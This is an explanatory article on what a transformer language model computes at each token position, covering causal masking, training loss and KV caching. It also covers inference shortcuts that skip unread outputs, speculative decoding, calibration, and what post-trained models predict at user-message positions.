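# What a language model's output at each position means, and why most of these outputs go unread

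## What does a language model output at each position?

A language model is a computer system that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. For example, after "so long and thanks for", a model should give "all" or "everything" a high probability and "of" or "wasn't" a low one (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. They write by using these probabilities to choose the next word, adding it to the text, and repeating.

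A language model makes a prediction after every word of the text it processes, so a text of a thousand words yields about a thousand predictions. Only the last is useful for continuing the text, and people who use chatbots never see the others. During training, however, the model learns from all the earlier predictions too. What each prediction means depends on how the model computes it.

### Tokens and positions

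Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's vocabulary is the full list of its tokens. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) shows that the sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie." can be split into 36 characters or 7 words. Splitting text into characters makes sequences very long, while using whole words requires a huge vocabulary and leaves no way to represent a word that is missing from it. Current models use a compromise in which common words are single tokens, rarer ones are split into pieces such as "cious" or "ing", and single characters stay in the vocabulary so that any word can be spelled out. In English, this gives close to one token per word. Other languages often need more, and Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of a paper by Einstein.

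If each word is one token, the text "the cat sat down" has four positions, from "the" at position 1 to "down" at position 4. Each position marks the end of a prefix, which is the token at that position and every token before it, so the prefix at position 2 is "the cat".

### From tokens to probabilities

Almost all large language models are transformers, neural networks that represent a text as a row of vectors (lists of numbers), one per position. The model first looks up a learned vector for each token. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector at every position. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state, though many papers call it the residual stream. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, report that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and vectors of 16,384 numbers.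 For "the cat sat down", it would compute 126 hidden states at each of four positions, or 504 in all.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by one more learned matrix, the unembedding, to produce a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores, called logits, can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The chapter *Large Language Models* in the same textbook gives a toy example with a vocabulary of four words, "all", "the", "your" and "that". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all four would leave them unchanged. The logit for "all" is 0.3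 higher than the logit for "the", which makes "all" *e*^0.3, or 1.35, times as probable.

The model carries out this last step at every position, with the same matrix each time. Phuong and Hutter write the result as a grid with one row per vocabulary token and one column per position. Column *t* is the output at position *t*, and it holds each vocabulary token's probability of appearing at position *t* + 1, given tokens 1 to *t*. For "the cat sat down", the output at position 1 gives the probabilities for what follows "the", the output at position 2 gives them for what follows "the cat", and so on. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so it would return four columns of about 128,000 probabilities each.

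The shift by one place confuses many newcomers. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *(first token generation puzzle)Why does transformers take the last dimension as output*, a user gave Llama 2 a prompt of 11 tokens and received 11 sets of 32,000 logits, but had expected 12, one for each old token plus one for a new token. The first reply explained that the logits at position 5 are for token 6, which is already in the prompt, and those at position 11 are for token 12, which does not exist yet. The model produces one set of logits per input token because each token ends a prefix.

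### The causal mask

Each transformer layer has two steps. In the attention step, each position gathers information from other positions. In the feed-forward step, the model transforms each position's vector separately. Positions interact only in the attention step, as Dive into Deep Learning's *The Transformer Block* points out, so a limit on attention limits the flow of information through the whole model.

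Models that write from left to right have such a limit, the causal mask. It lets a position read itself and earlier positions, and nothing later. "Reading" is arithmetic here. At position 3, "sat", one attention step goes as follows:

1. From the vector at each position the model computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value.
2. It multiplies the query at position 3 with the key at every position. Each product is a score for how much that position matters to "sat".
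3. The mask replaces the score for position 4, "down", with minus infinity.
4. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Because *e* to the power of minus infinity is zero, "down" gets a weight of exactly zero.
5. The model adds up the values at positions 1 to 3, each multiplied by its weight, and uses the sum to update the vector for "sat".

Four tokens give sixteen pairs of query and key. Six of the pairs would have a position read a later one, and the mask blocks those six. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the rule into a formula for the weight that position *t* gives to position *s*, where *s* is no later than *t*:

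weight(*t*, *s*) = exp(qₜ · kₛ) / Σ exp(qₜ · kᵣ), with the sum running over all *r* ≤ *t*

The mask would fail without the limit on the sum in the denominator. If a model computed weights over all four positions and then deleted the fourth, a high score for "down" would already have shrunk the weights on "the", "cat" and "sat", leaking some information about the later word to an earlier position. Masking the scores before softmax prevents this.

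The output at a position is what the model would give if the text stopped there. In "the cat sat down", the vector at position 2 initially depends only on the token "cat" and its place in the text. The first layer mixes in only position 1, so the new vector depends on "the cat". The second layer again combines positions 1 and 2, whose vectors now depend on "the" and "the cat". The same holds at every layer above, so no later word can affect the vector at position 2. The unembedding then treats each position separately. The output at position 2 is therefore the same list of probabilities, up to rounding error, as the final output for the text "the cat". Replacing "sat down" with "ran off" would not change the outputs at positions 1 and 2.

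### Why the earlier outputs do not repeat the input

The blog post *Questions I had about transformers* records a natural but mistaken guess that the outputs at earlier positions are trivial. The reasoning is that the model already has the whole text, so perhaps each output simply assigns near-certainty to the word at that position. The post also reports that ChatGPT confirmed the guess.

The output at position 2 is a prediction of the word after "cat", not of "cat" itself. That next word, "sat", is in the input, but the mask keeps it out of every computation that leads to this output, so the prediction can be badly wrong. A model might well give "sat" a probability of 0.10 and spread the other 0.90 over "is", "was", "in" and thousands of other tokens.

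Without the mask, a model could learn to copy each answer from the next position, and training would reward it for doing so. Jurafsky and Martin write that "guessing the next word is pretty simple if you already know it". The resulting model would be useless for generating text, because there would be no next position to copy from. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, combines the mask with the shift by one place so that each prediction can depend only on tokens before the one being predicted.

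Researchers number predictions in two ways, and mixing them causes off-by-one errors. Vaswani and colleagues number a prediction by the position of the token being predicted, so the prediction of "sat" is the one for position 3. Phuong and Hutter number it by the position where the model makes it, so the same prediction is the output at position 2. That output makes full use of "cat", the token at position 2, but mixing the two conventions leads to the false claim that an output ignores the token at its own position.

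### How training grades the outputs

A model's weights, the adjustable values in its matrices, start as random numbers, so its first forecasts are worthless. Training improves these forecasts by comparing each output with the token that actually came next. No one has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens. The usual measure of error is surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Surprisal is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

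Suppose a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.02 after "the", "sat" 0.10 after "the cat", and "down" 0.25 after "the cat sat".

| Position | Prefix | Next token in the text | Probability the model gave it | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | cat | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| 2 | the cat | sat | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 3 | the cat sat | down | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 4 | the cat sat down | none | no grade | no grade |

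The mean of the three surprisals, 2.53 nats, is the training loss, which training is designed to reduce. This loss is called cross-entropy, and its general formula has a term for every token in the vocabulary: the token's true probability multiplied by the logarithm of its predicted probability. *Large Language Models* shows that only one term remains, because the actual next token is treated as having a true probability of 1 and every other token has 0. So the loss at position 2 is 2.30 whether the model assigned the other 0.90 to "is" or to "purple".

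The correction that follows does depend on how the model spread the 0.90 over the wrong tokens. Training changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. At a given position, the slope of the loss with respect to a token's logit is the token's predicted probability, minus 1 if the token is the right one. At position 2 the slope for "sat" is −0.90, so a step pushes its logit up strongly. If "is" had a probability of 0.30, the same step would push its logit down a third as hard. The logit of a token that the model had given almost no probability would hardly move.

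The model's top prediction never enters the text during this process. Even if the model ranked "is" above "sat" after "the cat", the prefix at position 3 is still "the cat sat", because that is what the text contains. This practice is called teacher forcing. Jurafsky and Martin compare it to a guessing game that the mathematician Claude Shannon described in 1951, in which a player guesses a passage piece by piece and hears the right answer after each mistake. Shannon's players guessed letters, and they made the most mistakes at the beginnings of words and wherever many continuations were possible. A language model's surprisals vary in much the same way. The surprisal of "cat" after "the" is almost three times that of "down" after "the cat sat".

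By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each taken given everything before it. The model therefore assigns the continuation "cat sat down", given "the", a probability of 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the three surprisals add up to 7.60 nats, which is minus the natural logarithm of 0.0005. Lowering the loss on a text is therefore the same as raising the probability that the model assigns to it.

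Researchers often report perplexity instead of the loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the mean surprisal, here 12.6, which is the score a model would get by choosing among 12.6 equally likely tokens at every step. It is also the cube root of 2,000, because the whole continuation has a probability of 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, and contains three graded tokens. *Large Language Models* warns that perplexity depends on how a model cuts text into tokens. Suppose a second model split "down" into two tokens and gave the whole continuation the same probability. There would then be four graded tokens, and the perplexity would fall to the fourth root of 2,000, about 6.7, even though the second model predicts the text no better.

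No output predicts the first word, "the", because there is no position before it. Many models use a special start token in front of the text, and the output at that token then predicts the first word. The output at position 4, the last position, gives a probability for every token that could follow "the cat sat down". Training skips this output because the text contains no next token to compare it with, but a program needs it to continue the text.

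### Why training uses every position

Because of the causal mask, a model's output at each position is the same as if the text ended there. One training pass over a text of *n* tokens therefore yields *n* − 1 graded predictions. Training on final outputs alone would take *n* − 1 separate passes to produce the same predictions, with the model predicting "cat" from "the" in one pass, "sat" from "the cat" in the next, and so on.

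The saving is trivial for four tokens, but training texts are long. Jurafsky and Martin write that developers usually fill the whole window of text a model can take in at once, which for Llama 3 was 8,192 tokens in training. A single pass over such a window gives 8,191 graded predictions. Running every prefix separately would mean processing about 33.6 million tokens for the same predictions, some 4,000 times as many. The computation also suits the hardware, because the model can process all positions in parallel without needing the prediction from one to compute another. And since the prefixes range from one token to thousands, the model is trained to predict from both short and long beginnings, which it needs to do because people give it prompts of any length.

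Masked language models such as BERT, which Phuong and Hutter also describe, predict missing tokens instead of next tokens. Training blanks out random tokens, lets every position use the text on both sides, and scores only the predictions for the blanks. In "the cat ___ down", the output at position 3 is a prediction of the missing word, based on "down" as well as "the cat".

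## Why is only the last output used to write text?

Training uses the output at every position except the last, but a finished model writes text using only the last output. The program that runs the model already has every token of the prompt, so it needs only the output that predicts the token that comes next.

### Writing one token at a time

Suppose the prompt is "the cat sat down", again with one token per word.

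1. The program sends all four tokens through the model in a single pass, known as prefill. The model computes the hidden states at all four positions in parallel and stores the keys and values from every layer. This store is the key-value cache.
2. The program takes the output at position 4 and chooses a token from it. It can take the most probable token, which is greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities. Suppose it chooses "on".
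3. The program sends "on", and nothing else, through the model as position 5. In each layer the model computes a query, a key and a value for "on", adds the key and value to the cache, and uses the query to read the cached entries for positions 1 to 5.
4. The output at position 5 gives the probabilities for token 6. The program chooses again and returns to step 3, until it chooses a special end token or reaches a length limit.

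Steps 3 and 4 make up the decoding phase. Each decoding pass has one position and one output, which the program uses. The unread outputs therefore come from prefill, at every position of the prompt except the last. There can be many of them, because a chatbot's prompt includes its instructions, any documents and the conversation so far. If the prompt has about 131,000 tokens, writing the reply requires only one of the 131,000 or so corresponding outputs. *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for a prompt of that length on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 32 layers. Prefill took 22.9 seconds, and each token after that took 0.047 seconds.

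For each earlier position, such as "cat" at position 2, prefill can produce an output and, at every layer, a key and a value. The program discards the output but caches the keys and values because all later positions use them. They stay valid as the text grows because the causal mask prevents a new token from changing anything at an earlier position. Without the cache, the program would have to run the whole text through the model again for every new token, recomputing the same vectors.

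The cache is large. For the prompt of 131,000 tokens, Oh and colleagues report 16 GiB, which is 128 KiB per token, or 4 KiB per token in each of the 32 layers. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) reports 557 MB for about 3,800 tokens on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, although the text itself would fit in roughly 20 kilobytes.

Companies that run chatbots also reuse caches between conversations, since many prompts open with the same instructions. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) explains that the serving program vLLM stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens by default and looks for stored blocks that match a new request. The model then skips prefill for the shared part, which *Tutti* (2026) says lowers the cost per token by up to about 90%. The stored blocks contain keys and values but no outputs. Apart from rounding, a reply that starts from them is the same as one that starts with a fresh prefill, so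 the outputs at those positions aren't used to write it.

### Where the last layer's work goes

If nobody reads an output, some of the computation behind it is wasted too. How much depends on the point at which a layer computes its keys and values. He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *POP*, write out the formulas for one layer at one position, where *x* is the vector that enters the layer:

key = RoPE(LN(*x*) *W*ᴷ)

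value = LN(*x*) *W*ⱽ

LN rescales the vector, *W*ᴷ and *W*ⱽ are learned matrices, and RoPE rotates the key by an amount that depends on its position in the text. Both formulas use the vector as it enters the layer. The layer then updates the vector, first with the output of attention and then with the output of the feed-forward step, and passes it to the next layer.

Later positions can therefore read a layer's update only in higher layers, through keys and values computed from the updated vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, the update that layer 31 makes at "cat" enters layer 32, which uses it to compute a key and a value that "down" can read. Layer 32 is the last layer, so its own update at "cat" goes only to the unembedding, the matrix that produces the logits, and affects only the output at position 2. If the program discards that output, it could also delete the update without changing the reply.

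Layer 32 still has to compute a key and a value for "cat", because the computation for "down" uses them within that layer. He et al. estimate that this takes less than 5% of a full layer's computation in the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models. The rest of the last layer's work has no effect on the reply, except at the final prompt position. In a 32-layer model, this unused work is about 3% of the computation the layers do on a long prompt. The same work does matter in training, where the output at every position is graded.

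### The memory that unread outputs take up

The unembedding is the most obvious waste. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and each logit usually takes 2 bytes. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, keeping the logits at every position takes

100,000 × 128,256 × 2 bytes ≈ 25.7 GB,

while the logits at the last position take 0.26 MB. The full set is larger than the weights of the 8-billion-parameter model that produces it, which take about 16 GB at the same precision. Even at a single position, the logits need about twice as much memory as the keys and values from all 32 layers.

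The widely used Transformers library once computed logits for every position when writing text, but used only those at the last position. A user pointed this out in another Hugging Face forum thread, on the output dimension of language models. The user's example was BLOOM-560M, a small model with a large vocabulary of 250,880 tokens. For 64 prompts of 500 tokens each, the logits alone took up 14.95 GiB, about 14 times the size of the model's weights. The user asked whether avoiding this would require retraining the model from scratch.

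The unembedding treats each position separately, so skipping the logits for earlier positions doesn't change the probabilities for the next token. The library's developers removed this calculation, which they called "useless", in a commit titled *Reducing memory usage*. They added a setting, `num_logits_to_keep`, for the number of positions whose logits the model should compute, and made the text-writing function use it by default. They began with Llama and Mistral and then extended the change to other widely used models. Skipping these logits can save time as well as memory. *Elide logits if the logits pointer parameter is NULL*, a similar change to another open-source library, made processing a large prompt up to 20% faster.

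### Skipping deep layers for the prompt

Skipping the unembedding and the last layer's update at earlier positions doesn't change the reply. Skipping more could change it, because updates from every other layer can reach later positions through at least one layer above. The number of layers above shrinks towards the top, from twelve for layer 20 of 32 to one for layer 31. In 2026, several groups tested how much the deep layers at prompt positions contribute to the text that follows, mostly because skipping them would shorten the wait for a reply.

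He and colleagues first estimated how much a model's loss would rise if they switched off each layer, separately for prompt tokens and for generated tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B, the final layers mattered most for generated tokens and barely mattered for prompt tokens. The team then skipped the last third of the layers for every prompt token except the final one. Each skipped layer still computed keys and values, using the output of the last layer that ran in full.

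On Llama-3.1-8B, this meant skipping 10 of 32 layers, and the average score on eight benchmarks fell from 70.2 to 68.5. On twelve benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 74.0 to 73.2 and Gemma-3-12B from 63.1 to 62.9. Prefill was up to 1.37 times as fast. None of the models were retrained.

The same paper includes variations on Qwen3-VL-8B that show which parts of the computation matter. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and HotpotQA contains questions about facts spread over several long documents.

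| Treatment of the prompt | GSM8K (%) | HotpotQA (score) |
|---|---|---|
| All layers run | 81.5 | 65.5 |
| Last third skipped, except for the final token | 80.2 | 63.1 |
| Last third skipped, final token included | 77.3 | 11.5 |
| Last third skipped, with no keys or values there | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Last half skipped, except for the final token | 78.5 | 34.7 |
| Last 60% skipped, except for the final token | 38.5 | 5.5 |
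| First third skipped, except for the final token | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The second and third rows differ in whether the deep layers run at the final position, whose output the program uses. Running them there raises the HotpotQA score from 11.5 to 63.1, and running them at all the other positions as well adds only 2.4 points. The effect on GSM8K is much smaller, probably because one bad first token can ruin a HotpotQA answer of a few words, while a worked solution gives the model room to recover. *Probe and Skip* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in Llama-3.1-8B from switching off only the attention updates in deep layers. Switching them off for every prompt token except the last had little effect, but including the last token caused a large drop in accuracy.

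In the fourth row, the model fails without the deep layers' keys and values for the prompt, even though those layers matter little at prompt positions. Generated tokens pass through all the layers and attend to the prompt's cached keys and values in each one, and the model was never trained with that cache empty. Keys and values computed from a vector that stopped changing two-thirds of the way up work almost as well as the real ones.

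A normally trained model uses the upper-layer keys and values of its prompt, but it can learn to answer most benchmark questions without them. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B so that every prompt token except the special start token went through only the first 24 of its 32 layers and added nothing to the cache in the last eight. The model averaged 51.2 on eleven benchmarks, compared with 51.4 for a version with the same fine-tuning and all its layers. It used a quarter less cache memory, and for the longest prompts the wait for the first token fell from 22.9 to 17.2 seconds. Without the start token in the upper layers, the average was 49.1. When the team imposed the 24-layer limit on a model that had not been trained with it, the exact-match score on HotpotQA fell from 55.4 to 37.5.

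This works up to a point, but when prompt tokens went through only the first 16 layers, the fine-tuned model's average score fell to 45.4 and its HotpotQA score to 29.1. Scores dropped more in reasoning and mathematics than in coding, where they hardly dropped. Later tokens evidently depend on what the middle layers compute at prompt positions.

### What skipping damages

*RidgeFill* (Johnston and Smith, 2026) skipped far more layers than He and colleagues did, but used a better guess of each skipped layer's input. It predicted the input to each later layer by multiplying the vector at an early layer by a matrix and adding a constant vector. Johnston and Smith fitted the matrix and constant vector by running the unmodified model once over sample text. Each later layer then computed its keys and values from the predicted input and skipped the rest of its computation.

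On Qwen3.8-27B, which has 64 layers, the shortcut began after layer 16. The last 4,096 tokens of the prompt still went through every layer, as did earlier tokens that received a lot of attention from the end of the prompt. The method skipped 30% of the arithmetic for prompts of 16,000 tokens and 42% for prompts of 120,000, which made prefill 1.25 to 1.31 times as fast. Scores on RULER, a set of long-text tests, fell by 1.2 points at 16,000 tokens and 1.4 points at 32,000. Accuracy on the LongBench v2 question set fell from 38.6% to 37.2%. The tests were too small to distinguish these drops from zero or to rule out losses of a few points.

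The damage was clearest when a model had to copy something exactly. In early trials, Johnston and Smith hid a number in a long text and asked for it, and the model returned every digit correctly except the last. It also had trouble with names and identifiers. These errors barely change average surprisal, because most tokens can be predicted without recalling a detail from thousands of tokens earlier. On Qwen3-8B, with the shortcut starting after layer 13 of 36, Johnston and Smith compared their fitted predictions with passing the vector up unchanged, as He and colleagues do. The two methods differed by 0.019 nats in average surprisal on text that the model could not copy from earlier in the document. But the model retrieved 93.7% of the hidden facts with the fitted predictions and 44.0% with the unchanged vector.

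Johnston and Smith also ran this test in the milder setting that He and colleagues used, where only the last third of the layers is missing. Retrieval fell from 99.8% to 94.1% on Llama-3.1-8B and stayed at 98.7% on Qwen3-8B.

A measurement by He and colleagues suggests why copying is the weak point. In the skipped layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, the stored values differed from those of the full model, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.46 (identical directions would give 1). But when the generated tokens combined these values through attention, the similarity of the results stayed above 0.96. Attention adds up values from many positions, so individual errors partly cancel. When a model copies a digit, most of the attention may fall on one position, so the other values do little to cancel its error.

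The experiments suggest that the top third or quarter of the layers works mainly on each position's own prediction. Nobody reads that prediction at prompt positions, so most of these layers' computation can be skipped there, though a model without special training loses some precision about details. The layers do contribute to the predictions at those positions, so a researcher who wanted those outputs would need every layer.

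Some models now have the shortcut built in. Johnston and Smith took their idea from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which was trained from the start with upper layers that compute their cache entries from the vector at a middle layer. In *DepthGraft* (2026), only the final prompt token passes through the deep layers, which reuse keys and values from the layers below. *TokenGate* (2026) uses a learned filter to select prompt tokens at an early layer, and the layers above never process the rest. A system that skips the upper layers for a prompt token has no finished output to discard at that position.

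### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding is the main exception to reading one output at a time. It produces text faster without changing what the large model would write. In ordinary decoding, the hardware must fetch all of the model's weights from memory to process a single token, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Johnston and Smith write that decoding "has compute to spare". Processing five tokens in one pass takes little longer than processing one, but the next four tokens are normally not known yet.

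Speculative decoding gets around this by guessing them. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Suppose the text so far is "the cat sat down" and the draft continues it with "on the mat and". The program gives the large model "down", the newest token, along with the four drafted ones, and reads the outputs at all five positions:

| Output at | Large model's top choice | Drafted token | Result |
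|---|---|---|---|
| down | on | on | keep |
| on | the | the | keep |
| the | rug | mat | replace with "rug" |
| mat | – | and | discard |
| and | – | none | discard |

The program adds "on the rug" to the text, so a single pass of the large model has produced three tokens. It then discards the last two outputs and the cache entries for "mat" and "and", because they were all computed for a text containing "mat", which "rug" has replaced. If all four guesses had been right, the output at "and" would have given a fifth token. Even if the first guess is wrong, the pass produces one correct token, as an ordinary pass would.

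As in training, one pass is enough because the drafted tokens after "on" cannot affect the output at "on". A reply in the vLLM forum thread *How does the forward pass in speculative decoding work?* describes the same procedure, in which the large model returns logits for each drafted token and the program compares them with the draft.

The table assumes greedy decoding. When the program draws tokens at random instead, it compares the two models' probabilities for each drafted token. If the large model's probability is at least as high as the small model's, the program keeps the token. Otherwise, it keeps the token with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the small model's. For example, if the small model gave "mat" a probability of 0.5 and the large model gives it 0.3, the program keeps "mat" 60% of the time. When the program rejects a token, it draws a replacement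 from the tokens that the large model rated higher than the small one did, in proportion to the difference. A poor draft makes the process slower, but the resulting text still follows the large model's probabilities exactly.

Speculative decoding reads the outputs at drafted tokens, which the program has not yet accepted. It does not need the outputs at earlier positions in the prompt because there is nothing to check there.

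## What does the probability distribution at a position mean?

A base model has only been trained to predict text, so its probabilities at a position estimate how often each token follows the prefix in text like its training text. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, changes what the probabilities mean, and the change is different for tokens in the user's message than for tokens in the assistant's reply.

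### Why training on surprisal produces frequencies

Suppose a prefix occurs many times in the training text, followed by token A 70% of the time and by token B 30% of the time. The model has only the prefix to go on, so it gives the same output every time. If it gives A a probability of *q* and B the rest, its average surprisal is

expected loss = −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)

| Probability given to A | Surprisal if A follows (nats) | Surprisal if B follows (nats) | Expected loss (nats) |
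|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 |
| 1.0 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

The average loss is lowest when the probability equals the frequency. Giving A a probability of 0.9 lowers the loss whenever A follows, but the increase when B follows more than cancels that reduction.

The training steps lead to the same result. When the model gives A a probability of 0.9, the slope of the loss for A's logit is −0.1 in 70% of cases and +0.9 in the other 30%. The average is +0.2, so training pushes the logit down. At a probability of 0.7, the average slope is zero and the corrections cancel out. The remaining loss of 0.611 nats is the entropy of the next token, and no model given only the prefix can get below it.

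Most prefixes of more than a few words occur only once in the training text, so counting which tokens follow them can't give useful frequencies. But the model uses the same weights for every prefix, and what it learns from one carries over to similar ones. Its output estimates how often each token would follow the prefix in text of the same kind, and the estimate can be poor.

### What the probabilities leave out

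These probabilities measure how likely a continuation is as text, so a likely continuation may be false. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a textbook that prints a wrong answer to a question and then explains the mistake. A base model that has learned this pattern might continue a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explain why C is incorrect. Better training data would not remove the problem, because good textbooks include wrong answers on purpose. Chan and colleagues found that the training text of OLMo 2, an openly documented model, includes a passage on a common mistake in applying supply and demand.

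An output also mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose 70% of the writers in a collection are American and always write "color", while the rest are British and always write "colour". Where the word first comes up in a text, a good model gives the two spellings probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. It would give the same probabilities to "red" and "black" in a record of a wheel that lands on red 70% of the time. In the first case the uncertainty is about which kind of writer produced the text, and in the second it comes from the randomness of the wheel. A single output doesn't show which kind of uncertainty is present, but later outputs do. After one "color", the probability of the American spelling should rise to nearly 1, while after one "red", the probability of another "red" should stay at 0.7.

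Because of the causal mask, the output at "bank" in "The bank was steep and muddy" has to allow for both money and rivers.

Each output covers only one token, which may be a small part of an answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) points out that a model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability of "Paris" as the first token is therefore lower than the probability that the model answers Paris.

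### How accurate base models' probabilities are

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. This is a modest standard, because someone who always forecasts the long-run average meets it. But it can be tested without knowing the true probability of any single event.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain why training on surprisal should produce calibration. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Lowering its confidence to 60% in all those cases would cut its expected loss on a simple right-or-wrong forecast from 0.696 to 0.673 nats. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss, and they assume that ordinary training finds any such adjustment that is easy to learn. For the argument to apply to whole answers, the model must also be able to estimate, before it starts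 writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

To test this, they sampled 50 answers to each question using the model's unmodified probabilities. They grouped answers with the same meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. The tests covered trivia, factual questions and mathematics, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including those with under a billion parameters. Small models were often wrong, but their confidence was correspondingly low.

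Base models were not calibrated in mathematics when they wrote out their working before answering. The most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but its share of the 50 was much smaller than its accuracy. This fits the theory, because a model that needs the working to reach an answer cannot easily estimate beforehand which answer it will give.

### Supervised tuning and the user's words

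Post-training usually begins with supervised tuning on example conversations. Special tokens, which together form the chat template, mark where each user message and each reply begins. The loss is still surprisal, but developers usually count it only for the tokens of the reply, a practice called prompt-loss masking.

Suppose the user's message is "What is the capital of France?" and the reply is "Paris". The training loss no longer includes the output at "capital", which predicts "of", but it gives full weight to the output at the marker that opens the reply, which predicts "Paris". Training still changes how the model processes the question, because the reply positions read keys and values from the question's positions.

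The 70/30 argument also holds in the reply, where the output is an estimate of how often each token comes next in the example replies.

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, tested whether masking is a good choice. They gave the prompt loss and the reply loss separate weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Standard masking is a prompt weight of 0 and a reply weight of 1. They tried all 35 combinations in which at least one weight was above zero on five base models and three sets of conversations, which produced 525 models.

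For three of the base models, they also measured the probabilities of the training conversations before and after tuning. Standard masking lowered the probability of the prompts. It hardly changed the probability of the replies, except in Mistral-7B. This is probably because the same weights produce the outputs at every position, so changes that improve the replies also alter the predictions inside the prompt, where there is no loss to correct them. In the Gemma and Llama models, the best-performing combination gave some weight to the prompt and raised its probability.

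The best combination scored on average 6.55% higher than standard masking across five benchmarks. Some of this gain comes from choosing the best of 35 combinations on the same benchmarks used to measure it. When Chatterjee and colleagues chose the best combination separately for each model, dataset and benchmark, its prompt weight was zero in 32 of 75 cases. In *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, Shi (2025) found that including the prompt in the loss helps most when prompts are long and replies short, or when there are few training examples. Masking is a convention, so how far a model's predictions of user messages have drifted depends partly on whether its developer followed it.

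### What post-trained models predict at user positions

The predictions at user positions remain informative even without direct training. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave post-trained Llama 3 models only the tokens that open a user's turn, and the models continued with plausible user questions. The team collected 4 million of these questions, with replies, to train other models. In the set from the larger model, more than half were requests for information, followed by creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics.

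Xu and colleagues report that this works even when tuning masked the loss on user messages. They suggest that models implicitly memorize what instructions look like, but leave the question open.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, followed it up with models whose post-training data is public. They generated text from OLMo 2 13B and searched its supervised training data for the closest match in meaning. Text generated after the user marker had an average similarity of 0.892, compared with 0.857 for text generated from the start-of-text token alone. Some generated questions differed from training examples only in details such as the answer options.

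Barbero and colleagues also tested Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained from a Qwen 2.5 base model with reinforcement learning. It reproduced some of its training questions word for word, although that training rewards answers and doesn't directly train the model to predict the questions. Many of these questions had become more probable than in the base model, some rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, and the researchers don't know why.

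A model can generate plausible questions without accurately predicting what people type. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) measured perplexity on real user messages from two conversation collections, WildChat and PRISM. They also trained "user models" on WildChat to predict the user's side of the conversation.

| Model | Perplexity on WildChat | Perplexity on PRISM |
|---|---|---|
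| Llama 3 8B, base | 98.29 | 89.98 |
| Llama 3 8B, post-trained | 26.19 | 40.25 |
| UserLM-8b, trained on user messages | 5.60 | 14.92 |

On PRISM, which none of the user models trained on, the user model gave the actual next token 2.7 times the probability that the post-trained model did (geometric mean over tokens). The post-trained model did much better than its base, which seems to contradict Chatterjee and colleagues, but the two teams used different post-training and different text. The layout may matter too. The 8-billion-parameter base model did worse on WildChat than a 1-billion-parameter one, which suggests that the test measured more than skill at predicting English.

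Predictions are weaker later in a conversation. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) tested 11 open models by having them answer a question and then continue as the user. It used an AI judge to check whether the new message responded to the conversation. With greedy decoding, most models produced almost no genuine follow-ups. Qwen3.5 models usually repeated the original question, gpt-oss models usually repeated the answer, and GLM-4.7 most often wrote planning notes as if still the assistant. Larger models did no better. The largest Qwen3.5 model solved 96.8% of the GSM8K problems but wrote a genuine follow-up after only 0.8% of them.

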